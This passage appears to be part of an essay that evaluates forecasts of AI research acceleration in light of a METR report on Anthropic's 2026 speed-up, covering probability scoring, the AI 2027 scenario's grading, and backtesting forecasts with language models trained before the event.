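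The figure of less than 4 percent came from a simulation with inputs Kokotajlo chose. It is not his overall probability for METR's finding, because the team publishes its overall judgements separately from its model's results. The figure also covers only the part of the speed-up that AI causes, whereas METR's factor of two covers every cause.

Comparing the two requires removing the effect of other causes. A factor of two is one doubling, and 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which agrees with the team's 1.7. The same method turns the benchmark estimate of 1.9 into 1.67, just short of the threshold. Taking 80 percent of the extra speed instead gives 1.72, so the event would count as having happened. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3, the first method gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4.

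Nobody knows whether the event with a probability below 4 percent occurred, and scoring the forecast as 0.92 or 4.6 bits would assume that it did. A better approach is to ask how much more likely METR's report was if the event happened than if it didn't. If it was four times as likely, the report's relative probability is 0.04 × 4 + 0.96, or 1.12, for a forecaster who said 4 percent, and 0.20 × 4 + 0.80, or 1.60, for an imaginary rival who said 20 percent. The report then favours the rival by about 1.4 to one, instead of the five to one that would apply if the event were known to have occurred.

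The same assumption affects what the first forecaster should now believe. Multiplying odds of 4 to 96 by four gives 16 to 96, or only a 14 percent chance that the event happened. METR's report would have to be more than 24 times as likely under a speed-up of 1.7 for the forecaster to think the event more likely than not. But METR's estimate reflects its staff's judgement as well as the data. They also started out sceptical and say they changed their minds after weeks with the data, so a reader who discounts the result again for being surprising may be counting the same scepticism twice. The conclusion probably depends mainly on how far to trust METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can see.

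It is also unclear what, if anything, went wrong in the model. Kokotajlo's August inputs for a simpler calculation put the speed-up in coding at 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. At that rate, coding would be about 2.5 times as fast in November and 20 times as fast in May 2028, the level at which he expected a company to prefer AI systems to its human software engineers. METR's result might mean that coding had sped up more than this, or that a given speed-up in coding did more for overall progress than the model assumed. These two explanations would require different changes to the model. The team considered changes to both its inputs and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

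### The November revision

The team revised its forecasts anyway. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. By 10 November every author expected one in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

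Several simple extrapolations support the change.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
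| Keep only the model's runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because most of them use Anthropic's data about itself from the same few months. If AECI exaggerates real progress or the staff are too enthusiastic, several rows would be wrong in the same direction.

The last row deserves particular caution. Filtering a simulation this way is a legitimate use of evidence, but it treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly and keeps only a small, extreme part of the original distribution. If the August model gave the event a 4 percent chance, 10,000 runs would leave 400, all of them runs in which everything happened to go fast. The forecasters noticed a related problem when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The forecast became slower, because the runs that fitted both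 months grew less steeply.

"Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" acknowledges that it was published in a hurry and that its modelling might contain errors. Its title is rather firmer than its forecasts. A large revision within three months can be reasonable, but if the August forecast could change this much after one report, its probability distribution was probably too narrow, and the November one may be too.

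### "This is not a surprise"

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by contrast, argues that anyone who made a big update because of the report had been making a mistake before it. Its author found neither the doubling nor the lack of bottlenecks surprising, had already made the major updates, and wondered why METR and others had not.

That may be true, but a claim like this is easy to make after the event, since hindsight makes people sincerely remember having expected what happened. A passage from before 5 November with a number in it would support the claim. The commentary instead cites what the companies had been saying and the figure of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, published six weeks earlier. These show that a substantial speed-up was public knowledge by late September, but not what probability anybody gave to a factor of two, so there is no forecast to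 score.

Some people had raised the possibility in time. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly because it overlooked a possible large acceleration of AI research. By the end of that month, Todd had also asked whether an acceleration had begun. McCandlish says Anthropic started planning the assessment with METR because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. They all had the direction right, but none of these statements gives a probability for an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 by November.

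Lifland and colleagues had published a model that anyone could use to look up a probability, so they are the ones with an embarrassing number on record. A review that criticises them but not the commentators who were unsurprised would encourage forecasters to be vague.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario is harder to grade than a probability because it contains hundreds of claims, and hardly any of them have a number attached. The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of actual events with the pace in the scenario. In its August update, the team concluded that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

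By August 2026, sixteen months had passed since the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, events had reached a point about 11 to 14 months into its timeline, so August 2026 looked like the scenario's March to June 2026. Comparing pace is a sensible way to grade a scenario because it gives partial credit for events that happen late.

The grade depends on which claims it covers. Three months later, the same team put the world five months *ahead* of *AI 2027*, judging by how much AI was speeding up progress. The two results don't contradict each other, since the first averages over many developments and the second concerns only one. But a supporter can quote the second and a critic the first, and both will be reporting the team's findings accurately.

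The authors also graded their own forecast. They know best what they meant, which helps with ambiguous passages but may tempt them to read those passages in their own favor. In a stricter review, outsiders would extract the claims, agree on how to settle each one, and weight them, all before the forecast dates arrive. Even then, the review would show how well one path matched events, but not whether the authors had given that path the right probability.

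### Judges who don't know the outcome

Ideally, a reviewer would get an opinion from someone who has read everything available before the event and doesn't know what happened. For an obscure event, the reviewer can find such people, give them the old documents and ask for a probability. But after a famous jump, everyone qualified to judge has heard about it.

A language model that finished training before the event seems like a good substitute for a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. Its training data contains no reports of the event, and the reviewer can ask it the same question hundreds of times with different sets of documents. Testing a forecasting method on past events is called backtesting.

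Later information is hard to keep out. A developer may state a cut-off date for a model's initial training and then fine-tune the model on examples written months later. If the model can search the web, filtering results by date isn't enough. nostalgebraist's page is dated 27 May 2024 but discusses METR's report from November 2026, so a search limited to 2024 could still return that discussion. A page can also keep its original date after its author corrects the text.

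The question itself may reveal the outcome. If a reviewer asks a model whether AI will speed up Anthropic's progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026, a capable model might infer that the threshold was taken from the result. The reviewer can make this harder to infer by also asking about other thresholds, such as 1.1, 1.4 and 2.5, about other companies, and about jumps that never happened.

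Hindsight can also enter through the choice of documents, which is a subtler problem. Suppose a model gives a jump a 30 percent chance after reading papers selected by a reviewer who knows the outcome, but a 12 percent chance after reading papers selected by a fixed rule, such as the 50 most cited of the previous year. (Both figures are invented.) The 18-point difference comes from the reviewer's hindsight in selecting the papers, and using a model with an earlier training cutoff would not remove it.

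Two checks take little effort. The reviewer can ask the model about things after its cut-off that nobody could have guessed, such as the exact score of a later release. If it does better than chance, later information has leaked. The reviewer should also score the model on a few hundred other questions from the same period, because an older model may be a bad forecaster. If it is, the 5 percent chance it gave a jump is only weak evidence of how foreseeable the jump was.

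Even a clean backtest would assess only forecasts based on the public record. Most of the strongest evidence about the acceleration at Anthropic was inside the company, and much of it still is. A model with a perfect July cut-off could estimate what a careful outsider should have believed in July, but not whether Anthropic's own researchers, who had the internal scores, should have believed the same.
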